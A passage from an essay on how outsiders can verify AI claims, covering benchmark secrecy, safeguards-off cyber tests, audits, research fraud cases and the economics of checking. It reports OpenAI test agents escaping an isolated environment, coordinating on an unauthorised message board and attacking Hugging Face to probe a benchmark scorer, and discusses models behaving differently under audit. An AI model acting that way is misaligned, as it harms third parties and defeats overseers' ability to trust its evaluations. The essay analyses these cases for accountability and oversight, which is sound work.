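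As a compromise between the two, NIST, the US standards institute, recommends that testers share transcripts, or a representative sample of tasks, and keep the rest hidden. Its example is SWE-bench, which tests whether AI agents can fix bugs in real software. People discovered that agents could sometimes find the official fix in the software's saved history. Because the benchmark's public repository held the agents' logs, others could work out how much this loophole had affected the scores.

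### What "safeguards off" means

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models could carry out serious cyberattacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra.

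Ordinary customers cannot repeat this test because AISI used models with their cyber safeguards disabled. A customer who asked the public version to attack a practice network would mostly be testing whether it refuses. AISI warns that its results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, where the safeguards are on. Another institute would need OpenAI's permission to use the unrestricted models and AISI's permission to use the network.

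Outsiders also depend on AISI to report problems with the test. AISI disclosed that a mistake in the set-up had given the models more initial access than it intended. Nobody without access to the network or the transcripts could have found the mistake. The result still shows that the models can do something very serious, but the task might have been harder with less initial access.

The phrase "safeguards off" can be misleading. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two kinds of access that OpenAI offers to approved defenders: GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, and a special model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In a test with requests for advanced security work, the ordinary Sol responded to 1.5%, Sol without those guardrails to 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber to 95%.

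Removing the guardrails around Sol therefore made almost no difference to this test, presumably because the model's own training still led it to refuse. A tester who assumed that this version showed Sol's full abilities would badly underestimate them. A report on a safeguards-off test is useful only if it states which safeguards the developer removed and how often the model still refused.

### Six days at OpenAI

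In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face could see the attack from its side, but finding out how the agents had organised it required reading their transcripts, which OpenAI held.

OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found in six days on the company's premises. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked,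 not at stealing its answers.

The transcripts are good evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence of why they did it. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that language models' explanations of their decisions often do not match how the models reached those decisions. Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts may be more informative, especially when many agents follow the same pattern, but the model produced that text too, so it may have the same problem.

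OpenAI originally arranged a two-day visit. It invited the investigators back to clarify how it had put the data together. After they pointed out gaps, it invited them a third time to give them a more complete set. METR praised its willingness to share more, but the investigators could not have obtained the extra transcripts without OpenAI's agreement.

OpenAI also limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned remedies. Except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, according to METR. Readers can't confirm this without seeing the removed material. Even with permission, repeating the work would be expensive, since the investigators used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits for experiments.

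### Grading an audit

In January 2026, Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Miles Brundage had founded AVERI, an institute that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence readers should have in an audit's findings.

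At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can comment mainly on a particular system. AAL-1 corresponds to the best audits at the time, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all leading developers. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at how it manages risk. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, so a determined company could still mislead its auditors to some extent, even in the best available audit.

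An AI company could give its auditors a better-behaved model than the one its customers use. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this as the "Volkswagen problem" in a podcast for the legal publication Lawfare. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. More queries to the auditors' copy of the model would not reveal that customers were using a different one. The auditors would have to establish that the two models were the same, perhaps with cryptographic commitments or attestation.

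Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if nobody outside can buy it. The July attack, for example, came from agents that OpenAI was running internally. They also propose that an audit's findings lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. A company can change its model a week after an audit, so the findings may not last as long as a kernel's verdict on a mathematical proof, which remains valid unless someone finds a bug.

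Auditors can examine a model's internals without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues describe a system in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and the company then runs them on the real one. Auditors could also send commands over a network, or work in a secure room at the company. Remote access needs careful design, because harmless-looking numbers can reveal the weights. If an auditor knows that an activation is 2 and learns that its product with a secret weight is 0.6, she can calculate that the weight is 0.3. With enough such products, she could reconstruct the model.

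The full audit report would go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. The public would see at most a summary or a redacted version.

### The test nobody outside can describe

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, noted in August that the White House had announced the framework but was not making it public. Officials were still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

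For the UK test, outsiders know what AISI was trying to find out, which models it used, and what counted as success. Without such details about the US framework, they cannot say exactly what a model has passed. Clearance might mean that the model cannot carry out a major cyberattack, that it can but has adequate safeguards, or only that officials ran out of time.

The answer could have large consequences for developers. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the arrangement as a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July.

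Officials have good reason to hide the exact test questions, since developers could train their models on them and attackers might learn from them. These seem much weaker reasons for hiding the kinds of risk they test for, or what happens when a model fails.

### When the tested company has the questions

FrontierMath shows that a secret test can still be exposed to the company that most needs to be kept away from it. The research organisation Epoch AI introduced this set of very difficult mathematics problems in November 2024 and kept nearly all of them private so that AI models could not learn the answers. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models.

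Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In *Clarifying the creation and use of the FrontierMath benchmark* (2025), Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing this earlier, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch's staff admitted that they should have insisted on being more open with the contributors.

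None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, since a developer can use a test to measure progress without training on it. But outsiders could see neither the questions nor the training data, so they had to rely on a promise from the company whose score was in question.

To provide better evidence, Epoch prepared 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. If a model did much better on the other problems than on these, that would suggest the solutions had leaked into its training. But the comparison can detect only a large effect. If a model solves about a quarter of such problems, chance alone typically moves its score on 50 of them by about six percentage points in either direction, so an unfair advantage of five points would probably go unnoticed.

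When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it independently and got a score of about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems, and the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. The lower score therefore did not refute the original claim, but it was a better guide for customers because it was independent and applied to the model they could buy.

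### Two datasets nobody else had seen

Also in November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an experiment at a large, unnamed American company that had supposedly given an AI tool to its 1,018 materials scientists in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two of the best-known researchers on technology and work, praised it publicly.

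The company was anonymous and its data confidential, so readers could check whether the statistical methods were suitable but not whether the experiment had taken place. In January 2025, a computer scientist who knew about materials research asked Acemoglu and Autor how the tool worked, and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have made such gains. They could not resolve his doubts and took them to MIT. On 16 May, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from arXiv.

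MIT did not explain what it had found, citing student privacy law and its own policy. Most readers therefore still had to rely on someone's word, now MIT's instead of the author's. MIT's word is much better evidence, because MIT had looked into the matter and the announcement was embarrassing for the university. But an outsider still can't tell from the announcement which parts of the paper, if any, were true.

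The same weakness had done more immediate harm during the COVID-19 pandemic. On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study by Mandeep Mehra, Sapan Desai and two colleagues. It reported that patients who took the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine were more likely to die. The data supposedly covered 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals and came from Surgisphere, a small company that Desai ran. Three days later, the World Health Organization announced that it had paused its trial of hydroxychloroquine.

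Outsiders had no access to the records, but they could compare the paper with public statistics. *The Guardian* noticed that the study included 73 deaths in Australia by 21 April, when the country had recorded only 67. Surgisphere said it had assigned an Asian hospital to Australia by mistake. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter listing other problems and asking for an independent review.

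The three authors who did not work for Surgisphere arranged a review. The company refused to give the reviewers its full dataset, saying that this would break its agreements with clients. On 4 June, those three authors, who had never been able to check the records themselves, retracted the paper because they could no longer vouch for the data.

Cross-checking against public facts worked quickly here because the claims were detailed and many people cared about them. A less famous paper might not have attracted that scrutiny, and a more careful forger would have made the totals agree.

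### Letting one trusted body rerun the analysis

Other researchers often cannot get confidential data, but a single trusted organisation might. Christophe Pérignon and colleagues (2019), in *Certify reproducibility with confidential data*, describe such an arrangement in France. A secure data centre called CASD holds detailed records from the tax authorities, the statistics office and other public bodies. Researchers work on the data remotely through special terminals and can't download them. A separate organisation, cascad, checks their results:

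1. The researcher analyses the data inside the secure centre and writes a paper.
2. She sends cascad the paper and the code that produced its results.
3. A reviewer at cascad, who also has permission to use the data, runs the code in a copy of her secure workspace.
4. The reviewer compares the output with the tables and figures in the paper, and cascad issues a certificate describing how well they match.

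When an analysis uses private data such as tax returns, someone with access to the data and no stake in the result can rerun the code and certify that it reproduces the reported figures. A journal editor can then rely on the certificate without seeing the tax returns. Rerunning the code catches altered figures, missing steps and code that does not run, though the certifier may be the only person besides the original analyst to have run the check.

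Readers still have to trust that cascad did its work honestly and that the original records are accurate. They also need to judge whether the analysis makes sense, because rerunning a bad analysis correctly gives the same bad answer. They can judge the analysis themselves if the code is public.

In the French arrangement, the data come directly from public bodies, so the researcher cannot invent them. In the MIT case, a certifier would have had to get the records from the company itself. With only a file and some code from Toner-Rodgers, the certifier could have confirmed that the code turned the file into the published tables, but not that any company had carried out the experiment. Surgisphere's reviewers asked for what they needed, and Surgisphere's refusal to provide it was the strongest warning sign readers got.

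### How much secrecy is justified?

Privacy is a strong reason to restrict access to medical and tax records, because the people a leak would harm usually had no say in the research. Removing names is often not enough to protect them. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth together could identify 87% of Americans. But people other than the original researcher can still be given access under restrictions. The French centre, for example, protects taxpayers' privacy while letting someone else check the work.

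AI companies also want to protect trade secrets, above all the weights. Casper and colleagues argue that secure rooms, remote access and confidentiality agreements can reduce the risk from auditors to about the level companies already accept. Developers regularly hire researchers from their competitors, and those researchers may take more useful knowledge with them than an auditor could. This is a good argument for admitting a few auditors, but it would not justify publishing the weights. Outsiders can't easily judge a company's claim that a document is too sensitive to share, and the company has an obvious interest in saying the same about embarrassing documents.

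Dangerous capabilities are the best reason to keep the number of checkers small. If a model without safeguards can break into a well-defended network, letting everyone who wants to verify this have the model would also give it to criminals. A developer that publishes weights cannot take them back, and users can remove the safeguards with a little fine-tuning. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 experts from about 80 countries to inspect nuclear sites that ordinary people may not enter.

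Such a danger justifies restricting the model and perhaps the details of a successful attack, but not concealing who ran the test, what access they had or whether the model passed. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies should keep many details confidential, and argue that this is why independent auditors need to see them. If several auditors from different organisations saw the secret evidence, the public would at least not have to rely on only one.

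### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must evaluate their models and look for ways to make them misbehave, but the Act itself does not require them to hire outsiders for this.

The European Commission's July 2025 code of practice goes further. Developers that sign it agree to use qualified independent evaluators before releasing a model. The two main exceptions are for models similar in safety to one that has already gone through the process, and for developers that have searched properly for evaluators and found none. After release, developers have to give suitable outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including the version with the fewest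 safeguards and its written reasoning. Signing is voluntary, and a company that does not sign can show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

The Act also lets the Commission examine a model without an invitation from the developer. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through queries or other technical means. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. The developer would no longer choose who examines the model, but the public would still depend on the Commission's account of what the experts found.

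In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits of the largest developers, but the governor vetoed it. The law that replaced it, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies, including how they use outside assessors. They must also disclose the extent to which outside assessors took part in testing a new model, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

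New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows the Californian law closely and does not require an independent audit either. Rozenshtein and Brundage discussed both laws as examples of weak regulation. The laws have some value for outsiders, who can hold a company to its published policy and notice if it stops inviting evaluators. But neither law gives evaluators a right of access without the company's consent.

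## Relying on a check that others run

A legal right of access would let more people examine a closed model, but someone would still have to do it. Nobody needs permission to compile a Lean proof, yet nearly everyone who accepts that the Riemann hypothesis is true relies on the few dozen people who ran the check. Before deciding whether to trust the people who ran a check, a reader should find out whether anyone did, since it is easy to assume that a publicly checkable claim has been checked. The equal parameters that let attackers empty two cryptocurrency services in February were already public, but apparently nobody compared them until an attacker did.

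### The volunteer's dilemma

People may leave a check undone because each expects somebody else to do it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) modeled this problem as a simple game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Suppose N people each gain b if at least one of them checks a result, and anyone who checks loses c, which is less than b. A person who knew that nobody else would check should do it herself, since b − c is better than nothing, but if she knew that someone else would, she should leave it to them and keep the whole of b.

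The ideal outcome is for exactly one person to check, but Diekmann (1993) notes that a group usually can't achieve this without coordination. If the people can't coordinate and all behave alike, each will check with some probability. Let q be the probability that a given person does not check. The other N − 1 people all fail to check with probability q^(N−1), so someone who leaves it to them gains b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. Someone who checks is certain of b − c. In equilibrium these must be equal, because otherwise everybody would prefer the better one:

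b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The probability that nobody checks is then

q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If checking costs a tenth of what it is worth to each person, so that c/b = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| People able to check | Chance that a given person checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |
| No limit | approaches 0% | approaches 10% |

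Adding people makes a check less likely. In equilibrium, the chance that none of a person's N − 1 companions checks is always c/b, here 10%. The chance that nobody checks is that 10% multiplied by the chance that she doesn't check. Her chance of not checking rises towards 100% as the group grows, so the chance that nobody checks rises towards 10%. In a large group about 2.3 people check on average, whether the group has a hundred members or a million.

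The calculation assumes that everyone has the same burdens and benefits, cares only about those, and decides without knowing what the others are doing. It also assumes that one check is enough and that everyone believes the person who ran it. People reduce this uncertainty when they announce on a forum that they are starting a check, and a second check has some value if readers doubt the first.

The benefit b depends on how likely users think an error is. Suppose a wrong result would cost each user $10,000 and a check costs $20. If users think there is a 1 in 50 chance of an error, the check is worth $200 to each of them, and c/b is 0.1. If they trust the developer more and put the chance at 1 in 1,000, the check is worth only $10, and no self-interested user will run it. A developer's good reputation can therefore lead users to check its work less.

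Lowering the cost of a check makes it more likely that someone runs it, since in a large group the chance that nobody does is roughly c/b. Cutting the cost from $20 to $2 would lower that chance from about 10% to about 1%. Paying checkers has a similar effect in theory, because a payment reduces their net cost, but someone paid just for reporting "accept" may not bother to check.

### People who want to be the one

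Some people like doing useful work even when others would do it for them. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, tried to measure how many. They put people in groups of two to eight and gave $10 to every member but one. Anyone with $10 could offer to give up a small sum, either $1 or $4, so that the member with nothing would receive the rest of $10. Everyone had 30 seconds to decide, and only the first volunteer paid. People who wanted somebody else to pay could wait until the last moment, so those who volunteered immediately probably wanted to do it themselves.

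When giving cost $1, 22% of people volunteered at once if donors stayed anonymous, and 36% did if the experimenters would name the donor to the room. At $4, the shares were 15% and 19%. The shares did not clearly change with group size.

A few such people can reverse the effect of group size. If 15% of people would always check, the chance that a group of ten contains none of them is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, but for a group of fifty it is 0.03%. Bergstrom and colleagues think this explains projects such as Linux, the free operating system, to which more than 12,000 programmers have contributed without pay. Far fewer than 15% of people would give up a day to compile 17 million lines of Lean. If the share were 1 in 1,000 and only 100 people could run the check, there would be a 90% chance that none of them would volunteer. If 10,000 people could run it, several almost certainly would.

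*An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) reports a laboratory test of the original game. People volunteered less often in larger groups, as Diekmann's model predicts, but cases in which nobody volunteered became rarer as groups grew, which contradicts the model. The paper attributes this to random variation in people's choices. It also reports that some people were much more willing to volunteer than others.

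Famous results attract volunteers. Within about a day of Alpöge's release, dozens of people had compiled his proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities publicly thanked everyone who had provided resources. OpenAI's October release drew no comparable rush of volunteers, and many of its results were still untested on 12 November, according to Xena. The Riemann hypothesis was a single problem that every mathematician had heard of, whereas 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with Lean code. If a few dozen volunteers had divided those theorems among themselves, each would have had several to check, and most of that work would probably have gone unnoticed. A result that interests only a few specialists may go unchecked even though millions of people own a computer that could check it.

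### Voters who did not read their ballots

People may not check something even when they are holding it. Some American polling places use ballot-marking devices, which are touch-screen computers that print a voter's choices on paper. The voter is supposed to read the printout before putting it into a scanner. Officials can later recount the paper to catch a faulty scanner, but only the voter can tell if the device printed the wrong name.

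For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020) bought voting machines on eBay and modified them to print one of the 13 contests on each ballot incorrectly. They set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and recruited 241 people to test what they described as a new type of voting machine.

Of the 91 people who received no special prompting, 40% looked at their printed ballot for at least two seconds. Only 6.6%, or six people, told a poll worker about the error. The other participants received various kinds of help:

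| Help | People | Looked at the ballot | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 6.7% |
| A reminder before voting | 30 | 47% | 6.7% |
| After printing, a reminder that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and a question after printing about whether they had reviewed each choice | 21 | 95% | 86% |

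The reminder after printing got nearly everyone to look, but few found the mistake. People did much better when they also had a written list to compare with the printout. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and people may take more care in a real election. But Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a study at a real polling place in which half the voters did not inspect their ballots and the other half spent an average of 3.9 seconds on 18 contests.

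Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) concluded in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* that most voters can verify a ballot but most do not. When Kortum (2022) required people to compare their ballots with a list, in a later experiment reported in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, they made four mistakes in 1,440 contests.

A low rate of checking also makes a cheat less likely to be caught. Bernhard and colleagues consider an election with a 1% margin and 1,000 voters at each polling place. The leader is ahead by ten votes at an average polling place, and switching a vote to the rival narrows the gap by two, so a cheat needs about five switches that voters fail to correct. If voters corrected 80% of altered ballots, the cheat would have to alter 25, and 20 people would complain. At the 6.6% rate, the cheat would have to alter between five and six, and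 only about one polling place in three would receive a complaint. Poll workers might well dismiss a lone complaint as the voter's own mistake, and even some participants who noticed the change thought they might have made one.

Twelve participants wrote that they would only be comfortable voting on paper, or that the paper record reassured them, but only three of the twelve had noticed that their own record was wrong. Someone who approves an AI agent's work after a quick glance may be making the same mistake, since the approval step is reassuring whether or not anyone checks the work properly.

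### The verifier's dilemma

Cryptocurrencies are an example where people lose money by checking. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain without a central authority. In Bitcoin, the owners of these computers, called miners, compete to solve a puzzle. The winner adds the next block of transactions to the ledger and collects a payment. Ethereum used a similar system in 2020. Miners are supposed to check each new block before they build on it, but Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* that Ethereum's miners received no reward for doing so.

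Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) called the miners' predicament the verifier's dilemma. Suppose checking takes up 1% of a miner's working time and one block in 10,000 is invalid. A miner who always checks loses about 1% of her income to rivals who are already working on the next puzzle. If she never checks, she occasionally wastes effort on a bad block, which costs her only about 0.01% of her income. Skipping the check therefore earns her more, as long as enough other miners keep rejecting bad blocks. But if most of them also skip it, a false entry can stay in the ledger.

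On 4 July 2015, just after a new Bitcoin rule came into force, a small miner produced a block that broke it. Miners with roughly half of the network's computing power had signalled that they would enforce the rule, but they were not fully checking blocks and built on the invalid one. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, blame the verifier's dilemma for the incident, which temporarily disrupted the network.

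Paying people to check large computations is not enough, because a lazy checker can say that everything is fine and collect the money. Paying only for errors found solves that problem, but checkers can lose money when errors are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a check costs $1 and the reward for an error is $500, a checker receives an average of 50 cents per check and so loses 50 cents. When the system works well and errors are rare, checkers therefore leave, and cheating becomes safer.

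TrueBit's solution is to keep the reward and add deliberate errors by paying the person solving a task, at random times, to submit a wrong answer. If 1% of answers contained a planted error, the checker in the example would earn about $5.50 per check and would have a reason to examine every answer, including those with no planted error. When a checker objects, the checker and solver narrow their disagreement to ever smaller parts of the computation until the network can settle it with little work. If each round halved the disputed part, a computation with a billion steps would take about 30 rounds.

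Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of planted errors the "Achilles' heel" of their system. The prizes have to be large, so people will look for ways to locate the planted errors without checking anything. The scheme also needs a way to settle disputes reliably and with little effort. A kernel can do this for a Lean proof, but a dispute over a proof in ordinary prose would need another scarce expert as judge.

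Rewards for objections can also attract bad ones, as the developers of curl found when AI-written reports overwhelmed their bug bounty scheme. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) proposes combining rewards for finding errors with penalties for false alarms. A deposit that people lose if their objection fails would discourage them from submitting whatever a chatbot suggests. But too large a deposit would also discourage an honest beginner who is only 60% sure she has found an error.

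### Why nobody can check everything

Even a conscientious person has to take most results on trust. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) began with beliefs he held without direct evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but life is too short to gather it for all of them. For some, he would also need talents he lacked. He had struggled with first-year calculus, so he might never be able to follow the evidence for relativity, however hard he tried.

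Hardwig argued that a layperson can rationally believe a claim she cannot check herself if she has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it. She can ask other experts about the first one, but then she is relying on them as well. If she insists on working everything out for herself, her beliefs will be cruder and less reliable than if she had deferred to experts.

Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, reporting a measurement of short-lived "charmed" particles. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One group then spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the pictures the experiment produced. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something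 without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the group and not to any single member.

Hardwig held that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert says. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this but agrees that experts depend on one another. Almassi's objection seems right for practical purposes. If a doctor's diagnoses are usually correct, hearing one should make a patient more confident that it is true, which is what evidence does. The conclusion that people have to rely on others holds either way.

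Public checks reduce this dependence but do not remove it. A reader who runs a Lean kernel on her own computer no longer has to trust Alpöge, but she still relies on the people who wrote the kernel and those who vetted Mathlib's definitions. AI proofs also break Hardwig's assumption that any chain of trust must end with somebody who has the evidence and understands it. Alpöge said he had not mastered large parts of his own proof, so for now the chain ends with people who know that several kernels accepted it.

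### Judging experts from outside

Hardwig thought that when experts disagree and a layperson cannot rank them, she must suspend judgement or choose on a non-rational basis. Another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, was more optimistic. In *Experts* (2001), he listed five kinds of evidence that could help her choose: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. He was writing about people, and some of these kinds of evidence weaken more than others when applied to AI outputs.

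A layperson usually can't judge an expert's technical claims, but she may be able to tell which of two experts is doing better in a debate. If one answers every objection and the other answers none, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first knows more. He warns that speed and polish are poor signs of expertise because skilled debaters can have both without knowing much. They are even poorer signs with AI systems, which can fluently answer any objection in seconds, even a correct one.

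A reader can learn more by checking the parts of an argument that need no expertise. Anyone could compare the number of Australian deaths in the Surgisphere study with the official count. A layperson can also look up the older NSA guidance that Hurst cited when he disagreed with Valsorda, but can't tell from it whether the curves are broken.

**Credentials.** A degree shows that established experts once judged its holder competent, but not that the holder has checked the result in question. Acemoglu and Autor had excellent credentials when they praised the paper about AI and materials scientists, but they had no way of knowing that its data were unreliable.

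A benchmark score is the closest thing to a degree for an AI model, but it is a less dependable guide. A person who can solve research problems can normally also cite her sources, so an employer can infer from her degree that she has abilities nobody tested. This inference is risky for AI models. GPT-6 Astra solved most of First Proof's October problems, but most of its solutions had inadequate citations. A developer can also replace a model with a new version under a similar name, and the old score may not apply to the new version.

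**Interests and biases.** A layperson can often find out who paid for a study even if she can't follow it. Goldman cites a 1999 review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole difference, but the difference is large enough to justify caution. An AI developer's report on its own model deserves less weight for the same reason. An accept is more convincing from someone who wanted to reject, such as a rival who searched for an error and found none.

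A bias that a whole field shares is harder for a layperson to notice, because every expert they consult may have it. An AI assistant has no financial stake in its answer, but it may lean towards the answer the user seems to want if its developer trained it to please users.

### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman showed that the number of experts who agree can be worthless as evidence, even though it seems the easiest evidence for a layperson to use. Suppose a reader thinks a proof is equally likely to be right or wrong, and a reviewer then accepts it. She accepts 90% of correct proofs and 30% of wrong ones, so her acceptance is three times as likely if the proof is right. The odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, and the reader should now be 75% confident in the proof.

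If a second reviewer also accepts the proof, the reader should multiply the odds again, this time by

P(second accepts, given that the first accepted and the proof is right) / P(second accepts, given that the first accepted and the proof is wrong)

The result depends on how the second reviewer reached her verdict. The percentages below are invented.

| Second reviewer | Accepts if the proof is right | Accepts if it is wrong | Reader's confidence |
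|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the proof independently | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Reads the first report, then skims the proof | 95% | 80% | 78% |
| Agrees with the first 80% of the time, right or wrong | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| Always copies the first verdict | 100% | 100% | 75% |

In the last two rows the second verdict adds nothing, and neither would a thousand more verdicts copied from the first. A small group of independent reviewers can therefore outweigh a large group who copied. If fifty reviewers accepted the proof by copying one colleague, and two others read it independently and rejected it, the reader's confidence that the proof is correct should fall to about 6%. The copied verdicts together multiply the odds that it is correct by 3, while each independent rejection divides them by 7, because these reviewers reject 70% of wrong proofs and 10% of correct ones.

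Experts can make the same mistake without copying each other because, as Goldman points out, people in a field often learn from the same third person. This is a particular problem with AI reviewers. Fifty runs of one model share the same training, so a misconception about a theorem may appear in most of them. Models from different companies are likely to be more independent, but much of their training text is the same. Human experts can lose their independence too if they all ask the same AI assistant before making up their minds. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that experts, unlike laypeople, should generally judge the evidence for themselves. If experts defer to each other, outsiders who count their opinions are counting the same opinion many times.

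For the same reason, Matthew Prince's warning about the NSA advisory would not become ten times as convincing if nine other executives repeated it after attending the same briefing. One cryptographer who had found the attack on her own would strengthen it much more than those nine executives would.

Checkers can be independent in some ways and not in others. The dozens of people who compiled the Riemann proof used different computers, and each could have discovered that the code did not build or that it produced a different file. Their agreement is excellent evidence against a faulty machine or a dishonest report. But they all used Lean and the same copy of Mathlib, so a mistake in Mathlib's definition of the zeta function would have affected every result. One number theorist reading that definition carefully would do far more to catch such a mistake than a hundredth person compiling the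 code. Separate kernels help guard against a bug in Lean's official kernel, unless they share code or ideas with it. Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug, so its acceptance of the false disproof would have been no further evidence that the disproof was correct.

### Using a track record

Goldman thought that an expert's past results might be a layperson's best guide. A layperson can't judge a prediction when the expert makes it, but may be able to judge it later. His example is a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. Only an astronomer can say today whether it will happen, but anyone in the street there will be able to see whether it does. Likewise, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can tell whether the car runs after the repair. If someone repeatedly gives right answers to questions with many possible answers, luck becomes a poor explanation.

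AI systems are well suited to this kind of test because they can answer thousands of questions quickly. For example, anyone can compare CASP's protein predictions with the measured structures once the contest is over. The record is useful only if somebody other than the developer chose the questions or published every attempt, because otherwise a company could announce only its ten best predictions out of a thousand.

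A short record also can't rule out a substantial error rate. If a model has answered 50 out of 50 randomly chosen questions correctly, its true error rate could still be almost 6%, or about one answer in 17. By the time a longer record exists, the developer may have replaced the model. A good record on questions whose answers are soon known may not carry over to harder ones. For example, a model may forecast next week's weather well but not the climate in 2100.

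A track record also depends on people having run the checks. OpenAI withdrew or repaired 17 of its 722 papers within days. At least about 2% of the papers therefore had errors, but the true share may be higher because few people had examined most of them. People will find any further errors only if they volunteer to read the rest.

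## Accountability and resistance to capture

Finding an error does little good if nobody has to act on it. *Accountability* requires both that someone can show a failure and that someone must answer for it, for instance by correcting the record, paying compensation or losing a licence. Either can be missing. A patient may catch a medical chatbot giving a wrong dose, then learn that its terms of use rule out any claim against the developer. Another developer may promise to compensate everyone its agents harm, but hold the only logs that could show what the agents did.

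Checkers are *captured* when they serve the interests of the people whose work they check, which can happen without bribes. An auditor who hopes to win the same contract next year has a reason to look less closely, and so does an official who hopes for a job in the industry.

### How a false claim survives

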